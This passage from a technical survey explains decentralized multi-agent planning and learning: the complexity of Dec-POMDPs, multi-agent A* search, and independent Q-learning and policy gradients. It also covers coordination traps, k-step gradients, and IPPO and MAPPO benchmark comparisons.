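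There is no general limit on how much a team can lose by forgetting. In the coin problem, a memoryless team earned 1/2 instead of 1. If agent 2 sees ten coin flips in turn and must name all ten at the end, a memoryless team earns about 0.001, while a team that remembers still earns 1. In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, agents lose nothing by forgetting as long as they know the current time step.

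### Sharing information late or in part

Even a one-step delay makes the problem harder than free and immediate sharing does, though far easier than no sharing at all.

The standard way to analyse partial sharing comes from control theory. It divides what each agent knows into common information, which all the agents have, and private information. An imagined coordinator has only the common information and chooses a rule for each agent that maps the agent's private information to an action. Each agent can work out the coordinator's choice from the common information, so no real coordinator is necessary. This turns the team's problem into a single-controller problem, but with a very large set of choices.

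Take two signal controllers with 10 local states and 2 actions each, which learn each other's local state and action one step late. At time $t$ the common information includes the last joint state $s$ and joint action $a$, and nothing earlier matters for predicting the current joint state $s'$. Each agent's only relevant private information is its own current state. If $\delta=(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ is the pair of rules, the backward method gives

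$$V_t(s,a)=\max_{\delta}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R\big(s',\delta(s')\big)+V_{t+1}\big(s',\delta(s')\big)\Big].$$

There are 400 combinations of $s$ and $a$, each with $2^{20}$ (about a million) pairs of rules, so a program can try them all. In general, finding the best $\delta$ is a team decision of the kind that made the colouring problem NP-hard. The whole policy is a table of polynomial size, so the problem is NP-complete. The number of rules grows quickly with longer delays. After three steps without news, an agent's private information can take 1,000 values, and there are $2^{1000}$ rules for it.

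The method works neatly here because the probabilities of the current state depend on $s$ and $a$, not on the agents' policies. They do depend on the policies when agents signal through their actions. In the version of the coin problem where agent 1 shows heads and hides tails, the coordinator can't interpret a blank without knowing agent 1's policy.

Control theorists describe such differences using information structures, which specify who knows what and when. A structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action can affect what another agent observes, the second agent also knows what the first knew when it acted. Witsenhausen's problem is not quasi-classical, because the second controller never learns $x_0$.

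Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, also let agents choose what to communicate. Some sharing happens automatically, and the agents can share more in exchange for a lower reward. If the automatic sharing leaves a structure that is not quasi-classical, the problem is intractable in general. For quasi-classical structures, they give conditions under which any additional sharing keeps the structure quasi-classical, and show that violating these conditions can make the problem hard again. For several examples that meet the conditions, planning and learning take quasi-polynomial time, meaning a bound such as $n^{\log_2 n}$. This grows much more slowly than exponential time, but for $n=1{,}000$ it is already about $10^{30}$.

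### Agents that are interchangeable

Symmetry also reduces the work. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, consider groups of agents that have the same actions and observations, where swapping two members of a group changes nothing. If 12 such agents each choose between actions $a$ and $b$, there are 495 ways for exactly 8 of them to choose $a$, all with the same effect. A table can replace these with one entry that records the counts, which reduces the 4,096 joint actions to 13 entries.

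Counting observations as well makes both the model's size and the computation needed to evaluate a policy polynomial in the number of agents, but it increases the number of policies. With two observations and a horizon of 2, each of the 12 agents has 8 local policies, so there are $8^{12}$, or about $7\times10^{10}$, joint policies. In the counted model, a policy maps each of 13 counts of observations to one of 13 counts of actions. Including the choice at the first step, there are $13^{14}$, or about $4\times10^{15}$, such policies. They would also require the agents to know the counts, which none of them sees.

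Karabulut and Braun instead count how many agents follow each local policy, since it doesn't matter which agent follows which. This leaves the 12 agents with just 50,388 distinct joint policies. For a fixed horizon, this number grows polynomially with the size of the group, but it grows very fast with the horizon. At horizon 3, each agent has 128 local policies, and the 12 agents have about $7\times10^{16}$ distinct combinations. The agents also have to be interchangeable, and most road junctions are not, because each has its own neighbours.

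### Multi-agent A*

Exact planners for general Dec-POMDPs build policies either backward from the last step or forward from the first. Backward planners list the possible local policies for the last few steps and drop any that another policy equals or beats for every state and every policy of the other agents. Most forward planners are versions of multi-agent A*, which Szer and colleagues introduced in 2005.

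Multi-agent A* searches a tree of partial policies, which fix the agents' actions for only the first few steps. For each one, it computes an upper bound on the total expected reward by adding the expected reward from those steps to an overestimate of the reward from the remaining steps. One way to get the overestimate is to assume that the agents can see the joint state from then on. The algorithm always extends the partial policy with the highest bound. It stops when the policy with the highest bound is complete, because no other policy can have a higher expected reward.

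In the coin problem with a fee, a small example, agent 1 decides before the coin lands whether agent 2 will see it. Letting agent 2 see it reduces the shared reward by 0.2. Agent 2 must name the result two steps later, when its state is blank again.

1. With "hide" fixed, a team that could see the joint state would earn 1. With "show" fixed, it would earn 0.8. The algorithm extends "hide".
2. Agent 2 can now only name heads or tails without having seen the coin. Both complete policies earn 0.5.
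3. The highest bound left is 0.8, so the algorithm extends "show". If agent 2 answers "heads" after seeing heads, the bound stays at 0.8. If it answers "tails", the bound falls to 0.3.
4. The algorithm extends the better of these with "tails" after seeing tails. This policy is complete and earns 0.8, which no other bound exceeds, so it is optimal.

The search never expanded the partial policy that gives the wrong answer for heads. Even if the search is stopped early, the highest bound in the tree is an upper limit on the optimal return.

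The original algorithm fixes a whole time step at once, for all agents and all their histories. In Dec-Tiger, at the fourth step, each of the two agents has 8 histories and 3 actions, so one partial policy has up to $3^{16}$, or 43 million, extensions. *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, 2024) describes a "small-step" search that fixes one action for one agent at one history, so each partial policy has only 3 extensions. For a horizon of 4, the tree has 30 levels instead of 4, but the search can use its bounds to discard a bad choice before combining it with millions of others. The planner in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) similarly treats the agents as if they chose in turn, which lengthens the horizon but makes each choice smaller.

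Clustering reduces the number of histories. If two histories give an agent the same beliefs about the state and about what the other agents have observed, the agent loses nothing by acting the same way after both. In Dec-Tiger, the order of the hints doesn't matter while both agents keep listening. "Left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same beliefs, so after three hints each agent has 4 clusters instead of 8 histories. This reduces the 43 million extensions to $3^8=6{,}561$.

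Better bounds matter as much as smaller search trees. A bound that assumes the agents will see the joint state is quick to compute, but it is far too optimistic when the main difficulty is the agents' limited information. Koops's exact algorithm instead computes a bound by assuming that the agents share only a small, fixed number of joint observations. This requires solving Dec-POMDPs with shorter horizons, which the algorithm does recursively.

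### How far the solvers get

Koops reports that the exact algorithm reaches longer horizons than earlier exact solvers on all the hard standard benchmarks, but these horizons are still short. For longer ones, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, use one approximate search to find a good policy and another to find a low upper bound on the optimal value. If the policy's value is close to the bound, the policy must be nearly optimal.

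The search for a policy bases each agent's action only on its last $k$ observations and also clusters these observation windows. It caps the number of partial policies it extends at each level of the tree, so that it can reach the end of a long horizon instead of spending all its time on early steps. The search for an upper bound assumes that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals, which keeps the number of possible beliefs from growing without limit.

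Koops and colleagues get their strongest result on Box Pushing, in which two robots on a small grid can each push a small box alone but must work together to push a large one. For horizons up to 100, the policies they found earn within 1% of the upper limit. Each robot has 5 possible observations, so at horizon 100 a policy with full memory would need about $10^{69}$ entries for the last step alone, while one that uses the last three observations needs at most 125. They report that their methods handle horizons more than ten times as long as exact solvers can.

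This does not contradict the hardness of approximation, which concerns the worst instances. In Box Pushing, what a robot saw thirty steps ago is of little use now, and Koops and colleagues observe that the most recent observations are often the most relevant in practice. To tell easy instances from hard ones in advance, Allen proposed a measure of how much the agents' actions influence the system's transitions and observations. In Allen's experiments, this measure correlated with the running time of optimal dynamic programming.

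All these planners start from a complete model and choose the agents' policies together. Box Pushing has two robots and a state set small enough to list. A traffic network with twenty junctions has far too many joint states to list, and a city rarely knows the transition probabilities.

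## Independent learning and where it gets stuck

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agents have to learn from experience. The simplest way is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, its own actions and the shared reward. If an agent keeps a table of Q-values, the table stays the same size however many partners the agent has.

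### Independent Q-learning

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent its own copy of Q-learning, a method that estimates the Q-function directly from samples. Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in local state $s_i$, receives reward $r$ and finds itself in local state $s_i'$. It then changes one entry of its table:

$$Q_i(s_i,a_i)\;\leftarrow\;Q_i(s_i,a_i)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s_i',b)-Q_i(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$

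The bracketed term is the difference between a fresh estimate of the return and the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the agent corrects. The agent also has to keep trying actions that look poor. Tan's agents choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random.

Tan tested the method on hunters that chase randomly moving prey across a grid, each seeing only the nearest prey within a limited range. When one hunter could catch a prey alone, independent hunters eventually did as well as hunters that exchanged their experience or policies, though they learned more slowly. When a capture took two hunters, the independent ones did badly. Each learned to walk straight towards the prey it could see, and if there were two prey, the hunters often went after different ones.

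Hunters that could also see each other started more slowly, because they had many more states to learn about, but soon overtook the others. They were faster even with a single prey, and Tan infers from this that they had learned better ways to approach it together. These hunters still trained separately, each with its own table, so much of what the independent hunters lacked was information about their partner rather than joint training.

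### Why the surroundings seem to change

Single-agent Q-learning converges to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers the learning rate slowly enough. The proof assumes a fixed MDP, and a learning partner breaks that assumption. For two agents, the chance that agent 1 moves from $s_1$ to $s_1'$ under action $a_1$ at time $t$ is

$$\bar P_t(s_1'\mid s_1,a_1)=\sum_{s_2,a_2}\Pr\nolimits_t(s_2\mid s_1)\;\pi_2(a_2\mid s_2)\;P_1\big(s_1'\mid (s_1,s_2),(a_1,a_2)\big).$$

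The physical law $P_1$ never changes, but the average $\bar P_t$ does, because agent 2 keeps revising $\pi_2$ and both agents' past behaviour affects which states $s_2$ tend to accompany a given $s_1$. For example, the eastern junction's queue grew with probability 0.5 under one western policy and 0.82 under another.

A game with one state isolates the effect. Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$. The team earns 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If agent 2 picks $a$ with probability $q$, agent 1 earns $2q$ on average from $a$ and $1-q$ from $b$. At $q=0.5$ these are 1 and 0.5, so $a$ is better. If agent 2 drifts to $q=0.1$, they become 0.2 and 0.9, so $b$ is better and what agent 1 has learned now favors the wrong action. Agent 1 also cannot tell whether a reward of 0 came from chance or from its partner's exploration.

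Large, simultaneous changes make this worse. Suppose agent 1 is playing $a$ and agent 2 is playing $b$, and each switches to the best reply to the other's last action. Agent 1 now plays $b$ and agent 2 plays $a$, so they earn 0 again and can keep swapping forever.

### The separate gradients add up to one gradient

Independent policy gradient replaces the table with an adjustable policy. Agent $i$ has a local policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i;\theta_i)$, where $h_i$ is whatever the agent is allowed to use, from its current local state to its whole history. After each run it estimates

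$$g_i=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\;G_t,\qquad G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,$$

and moves $\theta_i$ a small step along $g_i$. Every quantity here comes from the agent's own record and the shared reward.

It isn't obvious that agents who each climb alone, on shifting ground, are climbing anything together. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, proved that they are. Because the agents draw their actions separately, the joint policy is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

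$$\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_{j}\log\pi_j(a_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t}).$$

Agent $i$'s parameters appear in only one term, so differentiating with respect to $\theta_i$ removes all the others:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}).$$

Substituting this into the policy gradient for the whole team shows that agent $i$'s component is exactly the expected value of $g_i$. If $J(\theta)$ is the team's expected return, then

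$$\big(\mathbb{E}[g_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[g_n]\big)=\nabla J(\theta).$$

Given the same data and step size, separate learners and a central program that adjusts all the local policies make identical updates in every run, not just on average. In the one-state game, the team return is $J(p,q)=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, where $p$ is agent 1's probability of choosing $a$. Its derivative in $p$ is $3q-1$, which is the difference between $2q$ and $1-q$, the average returns that agent 1 measures by itself for its two actions.

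So for small enough steps, the changing environment each agent faces doesn't stop the team from improving. From the starting point where best replies swap forever, small gradient steps lead to both agents playing $a$, with a return of 2. This depends on the agents updating at the same time, taking small steps, and all receiving the *team's* reward. Some versions drop the last condition. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), for instance, each agent learns from its own reward, so the agents' gradients need not together form the gradient of any single function.

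The identity also shows the method's limit, because the agents climb $J$ over product policies, which cannot correlate one agent's random choices with another's. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a diet that should be vodka and pickles 10% of the time and milk and cereal the rest. If the drink and the food are chosen independently with the same frequencies, the meal is mismatched 18% of the time.

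### A poor peak from separate choices

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use the one-state game to show where the climb can end. Multiplying out gives

$$J(p,q)=1-p-q+3pq,\qquad \nabla J=(3q-1,\;3p-1).$$

If both probabilities are below 1/3, both derivatives are negative, and the agents move towards $p=q=0$. There they both play $b$ and earn 1, although 2 is possible. This corner is a strict local maximum. If each agent tries $a$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the return becomes $1-2\varepsilon+3\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.83 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and stays below 1 until $\varepsilon=2/3$.

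Whether this happens depends on where the agents start. With equal small steps, the difference between $p$ and $q$ shrinks, and their sum rises if it began above 2/3 and falls if it began below. If the starting point is uniformly random in the unit square, the agents finish at the poor corner with probability 2/9.

The peak at $(b,b)$ exists because the agents choose their actions separately, not because of partial observation, since there is nothing to observe. A central controller would assign a probability to each joint action, so its return, $2x_{aa}+x_{bb}$, is linear in those probabilities. Moving 1% of the probability from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$ raises the return by 0.01. Product policies also include the best joint action, but moving to it gradually from $(b,b)$ puts probability on mismatched actions, which earn nothing.

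The usual measure of whether a team has reached such a point is the Nash gap, the most that one agent could gain for the team by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. For agent $i$ it is

$$\text{NashGap}_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'}J(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J(\pi).$$

A joint policy is a Nash point when every agent's gap is zero. Both gaps are zero at $(b,b)$, but the team earns only half the reward it could.

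Peshkin and colleagues proved that every strict Nash point, where any change by a single agent lowers the return, is a local optimum for the separate learners. If some changes leave the return the same, the learners may escape it. In their example, agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 5 and a risky branch, where the team gets 10 if the agents' actions match and −10 if they don't. If agent 2 acts more or less at random, agent 1 does best to stay on the safe branch, and agent 2 then gains nothing by becoming predictable. The learners typically moved towards this arrangement at first. But their policies never gave any action a probability of exactly zero, so agent 1 occasionally took the risky branch, and agent 2's policy shifted slightly towards one action. Averaged over ten runs, the team's final return was close to 10.

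### Penalties for failed coordination

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied Q-learners in repeated one-state games. When the team earned 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, independent learners coordinated quickly, and over 100 runs they settled on each of the two matching pairs about half the time. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which see their partner's actions and estimate a value for every pair. These had much more information but did only slightly better. To choose an action, they averaged the pair values over the partner's past behaviour, which gives nearly the same numbers as an independent learner's table.

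Penalties for miscoordination can lead independent learners to a worse outcome. In one game, each agent has three actions. Two of the matching pairs give a shared reward of 10, the middle pair gives 2, and combining actions from the two good pairs gives a penalty. All other combinations give 0. If the penalty is 100 and the partner is still exploring uniformly, an action from a good pair averages $(10+0-100)/3=-30$, while the safe middle action averages $2/3$. Both agents therefore settle on the pair that gives 2. With a penalty below 8, the good actions have a higher average reward from the start.

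The climbing game of Claus and Boutilier has a more roundabout path:

| | Agent 1 plays $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays $b_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a uniformly exploring partner, $a_2$ and $b_2$ have the highest average returns, 3.67 and 1.67, so the learners start with that pair, which returns 5. Once agent 1 mostly plays $a_2$, agent 2 does better with $b_1$, which raises the return to 6. Agent 1 can then switch to $a_1$, which raises it to 7. From there, any change by one agent alone lowers the return. To reach the 11 in the corner, both agents must switch together, because the return is $-30$ if only one of them makes its switch.

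### When one observation covers several states

Limited observation causes a different problem. In the hidden-state example of Zhang, Shi and colleagues, agent 1 always sees the same thing and chooses $\ell$ or $r$. Agent 2 has no choices, and its state is L, M or R. The team earns 1 whenever that state is L or R. The action $\ell$ moves the state from R to M and from M to L, and keeps it at L. The action $r$ moves the state from L to M and from M to R, and keeps it at R.

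If agent 1 plays $\ell$ with probability $p$, the long-run share of time in M, and hence the average reward, is

$$d(M)=\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p+p^2},\qquad J(p)=1-d(M).$$

The team earns 2/3 at $p=1/2$, where the derivative is zero, and 10/13 (about 0.77) at $p=1/4$. Agent 1 could increase the team's reward by changing only its own policy, so a zero gradient doesn't even guarantee a Nash point.

In L, playing $\ell$ is better than average by 1/3. In R it is worse by 1/3, and in M it makes no difference. At $p=1/2$ the three states are equally common, so these differences average to zero. An exact critic, meaning a perfect estimate of the value of every joint state and action, wouldn't help, because Agent 1 can't act differently in L and R and its update has to average over them.

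However, gradient ascent can escape $p=1/2$ in this example. $J$ is lowest there, and any small disturbance sends gradient ascent towards always $\ell$ or always $r$, where the return approaches 1. The example does prove that the gradient can vanish at a poor policy, so theorems that conclude only that the gradient becomes small guarantee little about the return.

A hidden state can also trap learning at a poor policy, and DeWeese and Qu give an example with only one agent. A system has two states, left and right, and the agent can't tell them apart. It moves right with probability $\theta$ and left otherwise. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 per step, and staying on the right is free. With $\gamma=0.8$ and a 60% chance of starting on the left, always moving left costs 5.4 and always moving right costs 1.2. Yet if the agent usually moves left, a single move to the right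 costs 2 to get there and 2 to come back, compared with 1 per step for staying put. The gradient therefore favours the left, and the agent stays at 5.4. No small change of policy helps, but the agent could escape by itself with one large change, so this local optimum is not a Nash point. Peshkin and colleagues proved that separate learning can have such optima.

### The number-matching game

DeWeese and Qu's number-matching game combines separate choice with local observation. Each of the two agents sees only its own number, 0 or 1, and chooses its next number. The team earns 3 when both agents have 0 and 10 when both have 1, and it loses 5 each time an agent switches numbers. The discount factor is 0.9. The agents start with different numbers 74% of the time, both with 1 21% of the time, and both with 0 the rest of the time.

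DeWeese and Qu measure costs, so gains are negative and lower totals are better. Always choosing 1 has a cost of −95.8, the best possible. Always choosing 0 has a cost of −24.2, and gradient descent can't leave that policy. When the agents hold two 0s, always choosing 0 from then on has a total cost of −30. If one of them switches to 1 for a single step, the total is −17.5, because the team incurs a cost of 5, gets no gain for the mismatch and later incurs a cost again. If both switch for one step and then go back, the total is −18.

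DeWeese and Qu trace this to the ordinary policy gradient, which accounts only for single departures followed by a return to the old policy. Suppose the policy takes a new action with a tiny probability $d\theta$ at each step. A run with one such action has probability of order $d\theta$, but a run with two has probability of order $d\theta^2$, which vanishes from the derivative. The gradient therefore does not capture the benefit of switching in this game, because a switch raises the return only if it lasts.

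Their remedy, the $k$-step gradient, changes how the team explores. The program draws one of the 16 joint deterministic policies according to the current weights, has the agents follow it for $k$ steps, and then draws again. Drawing at every step ($k=1$) gives an ordinary stochastic policy. The Q-function in the gradient gives the cost of following a candidate policy for $k$ steps before returning to the current mixture. The table shows what happens if both agents try "always 1" while the team is stuck at "always 0".

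| Steps held, $k$ | Cost from two 0s if they try it | Cost if they don't | Average change in cost over all joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18.0 | −30 | +10.84 |
| 2 | −25.2 | −30 | +3.64 |
| 3 | −31.7 | −30 | −2.84 |

At $k=3$ the trial lowers the cost, and the method escapes the trap. In a second example, two agents in a corridor must choose between a nearby button and a better one farther away, and they can see each other in only one joint position. There the method needs $k=7$ to escape, and the cost falls from −41.7 towards −152.2.

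A program that adjusts all 16 probabilities would escape the number-matching trap if the starting odds were slightly different. At $k=1$, letting both agents keep whatever number they hold is only 0.017 worse on average than always choosing 0. If the agents started with two 1s 24% of the time instead of 21%, with correspondingly fewer mismatched starts, this joint change would lower the cost and the ordinary gradient would lead out of the trap. Independent learners would remain stuck whatever the starting odds, because the trap is a Nash point: as long as the partner always chooses 0, always choosing 0 is the best reply from every position.

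### What the k-step guarantee is worth

DeWeese and Qu prove that at any point where their method can stop, the expected cost of a policy drawn from the final mixture exceeds that of the best deterministic policy by at most

$$8\,\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest size of a one-step cost. After $T$ iterations of projected gradient descent there is one further term, which shrinks like $1/T$. This is an unusual result for agents with limited observation, because most theorems either assume away the poor local optima or promise only a small gradient.

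The bound is loose for small $k$. All discounted costs lie between $-g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no two policies can differ by more than $2g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem is therefore informative only when $8\gamma^k<2$, which at $\gamma=0.9$ means $k\ge14$. In the number-matching game, $g_{\max}=10$ and the trap has an excess cost of 71.6, so the bound first rules it out at $k=23$. The escape at $k=3$ is due to the particular numbers in that game.

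A larger $k$ is also a different kind of search. As $k$ grows, the team follows one drawn policy for so long that the objective approaches

$$\sum_{\pi'}w(\pi')\,J(\pi'),$$

where $w(\pi')$ is the probability of drawing the joint deterministic policy $\pi'$. This is linear in the weights and has no poor peaks, but only because the program is now comparing complete policies with one another. Twenty agents with 10 local states and 2 actions have $1024^{20}$, about $10^{60}$, and the program keeps a weight for each. The $1/T$ rate counts iterations and not the work inside one.

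The guarantee therefore doesn't contradict the hardness results, which show that finding the best memoryless joint policy is NP-hard. DeWeese and Qu acknowledge that computing the full $k$-step Q-function is infeasible for large problems. They suggest estimating it from samples and representing the weights with a generative model, and leave large experiments to future work. A sampled version might do well in practice, but the theorem would no longer cover it, because the theorem relies on every policy having its own adjustable weight.

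### When independent learners do reach a Nash point

Guarantees are stronger when every agent sees the joint state. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ then faces an ordinary MDP. In an MDP, every stationary point of policy gradient is optimal, provided the agent adjusts its action probabilities directly and the starting distribution covers every state. So when every agent is at a stationary point, each policy is a best response to the others, and the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

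The starting distribution matters even for a single agent that observes the full state. DeWeese and Qu start an agent in the middle of a seven-cell corridor with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right, beyond two penalty cells. Always moving left yields a return of 7.3 and always moving right yields 140.7, but an agent that has learned to go left never visits the right end, so its gradient contains no information about the reward there.

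Most of the theorems cover Markov potential games, a class slightly broader than teams. Agents in such a game may have different rewards, but a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. In a team with a shared reward, the potential is the team return. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) proves that independent policy gradient gets within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash point in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. It also shows that a Markov potential game can contain states in which the agents' immediate interests are directly opposed, and that a game may fail to be a Markov potential game even if every state, taken alone, is a potential game.

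Later work improved the rates. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that reaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash point in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ iterations when the gradients are exact, with no explicit dependence on the number of states. With estimated gradients, the method needs $O(1/\varepsilon^5)$ samples. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these rates give ten thousand iterations and ten billion samples, ignoring constants.

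Another line of work uses the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with its estimated value:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\bar Q_i(s,a_i)\Big).$$

Here $\bar Q_i$ is the Q-function averaged over the other agents' current choices, and $\eta$ is a step size. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that, with a small fixed step, the policies themselves converge to a Nash point. In its experiments, the method was faster than the plain gradient. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lowers the iteration count to $O(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as for a single agent. This rate is asymptotic, assumes exact evaluation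 of each policy, and depends on the gap in value between the best action and the next best.

All of these results guarantee a Nash point, but not necessarily a good one. In the one-state game, for example, the corner with reward 1 satisfies every one of these guarantees.

Exact updates are also a strong assumption when actions are continuous, as Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) point out in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. With exact updates, the average squared Nash gap falls in proportion to $n/K$ for $n$ agents and $K$ rounds. In practice, implementations usually replace the updated policy with the nearest Gaussian, which has a single peak. In their test game, moderate rewards lie on either side of zero, and a small chance of reaching a very valuable state lies near one of them. The Gaussian can't spread over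 both sides, so it narrows around zero and the agents largely stop exploring. Under their assumptions, one agent finds the valuable state with probability at most 0.45. If all $n$ agents have to succeed, the probability is at most $0.45^n$, or about 0.0003 for ten agents.

When agents see only their own states, the argument from the MDP no longer holds. With the others fixed, agent $i$ faces a partially observable problem, and gradient ascent may stop even when the agent has a better policy available. Teams with independent transitions and observations are an exception if the horizon is finite and the agents know the time step. Each agent's problem is then an MDP over its own local states, as the earlier theorem on memory showed. So if every local state can occur at every step, gradient ascent again stops only at Nash points, though these may be poor solutions. For networks of agents, Zhang,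 Shi and colleagues guarantee only a small gradient unless they add a strong bonus for randomness, which changes the objective.

### Independent against centrally trained methods

Many researchers train agents with information that the agents won't have later. In centralized training with decentralized execution, a program in a simulator may use the joint state while it trains, but the resulting policies use only local observations. The most common comparison is between two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and $\hat A$ is an estimate of how much better the action was than average, PPO maximizes the expected value of

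$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent estimates $\hat A$ with a critic that uses that agent's own observations, whereas the critic in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses the joint state.

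If both critics were exact, the two methods would optimize the same return over the same product policies and have the same poor local optima. A difference in their scores therefore reflects how well each one estimates and explores. A central critic does not keep agents from getting stuck in the one-state game.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO on 16 battle maps from StarCraft II. Each unit in a team sees only its surroundings, the team shares one reward, and the opponent is the game's built-in AI at its hardest setting. After ten million steps, IPPO's median win rate on the map corridor was 80%, against 0% for MAPPO. On another hard map, 6h_vs_8z, it was 60% against 9%. The MAPPO figures came from a separate paper, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' own program also did much worse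 on several hard maps when they gave it a central critic. They suggest that much of the full state is irrelevant to any one unit.

Without clipping, the same program performed poorly on all six maps in the test, and a lower learning rate did not make up the difference. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think clipping prevents the sudden policy changes that disrupt the other learners, which fits the example of the two agents that keep swapping actions. Their IPPO is only loosely independent, though, because the agents share the weights of one network. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) treats IPPO with shared weights as a separate variant.

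Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the traps of the small games didn't appear because a battle lasts many steps, so the units can build up coordination gradually and never all have to change their behavior at once. IPPO did fail in a separate test of theirs that required a simultaneous change.

This comparison did not settle the matter in favour of independent learning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO-based methods with little tuning were competitive with more elaborate ones on four sets of benchmarks, and that details of implementation had a large influence. Later results go both ways:

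| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft "corridor" (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues) | 80 | 0 | median win rate, % |
| StarCraft "3s5z_vs_3s6z" (same study) | 90 | 80 | median win rate, % |
| Moving to landmarks, 2025 | −23.19 | 1.92 | final reward |
| Redistribution among service centres, 2026 | −17.81 | −5.68 | mean reward, last 100 episodes |

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports the landmark figures after 5,000 episodes of training. IPPO earned far less reward than MAPPO, but its landmark coverage was 0.960, compared with 0.273 for MAPPO. If higher coverage is better, the independent agents did more of what the task's name suggests, so the reward must depend heavily on something other than coverage.

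The advantage of the central critic also shows in the outcomes of *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources among centres. After 30,000 training episodes, MAPPO provided 11.4% more service across the network and 31% more at the worst-served centre. In the battle simulator of *TABX* (2026), however, IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, and both did well in most of the others. Independent Q-learning usually lost there to QMIX, which trains the agents' separate Q-functions together by combining them into one team value that never falls when any of them rises.

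None of these benchmarks has a known optimum, so outperforming the other method doesn't show that a method is near the best joint policy. Peshkin and colleagues had the same problem in 2000 with a small simulated soccer game. Their separate learners played well against fixed opponents and got worse when the researchers removed passing, so the learners had learned to cooperate. But solving the game exactly was impractical, so nobody could say how much better a team might do.

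If the agents can see everything and communicate freely when they act, there is little reason to train them separately. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, train such a team as one agent. Their network first produces a shared plan and then chooses all the actions given that plan, which allows the correlated choices that product policies rule out. It outperformed MAPPO-style and sequential methods on StarCraft, simulated robots and football. They motivate it with a game that gives a reward of 100 for one matching pair of actions, 1 for the other, and −100 for one of the mismatches. Exact gradient ascent from even odds actually finds the 100, because the agent that can aim for it without risking the −100 shifts its policy first, which makes the risky action safe for its partner. Learning from samples is less reliable, because an early −100 can steer the team away from the 100.

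To find where a trained team is likely to fail, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the agents' highest Q-values at the start of an episode. Agents with the same reward should expect about the same return, so if one expects 100 and another 20, something is probably wrong. In most of their experiments, starting states with a large gap produced more failures than randomly chosen ones, and finding them required no simulation. However, a gap can be legitimate when agents see different things, as in the coin problem, where only one agent sees the coin. The check also misses two agents stuck at $(b,b)$ in the one-state game, because both expect exactly 1 and there is no gap.

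## Networks in which distant agents matter little

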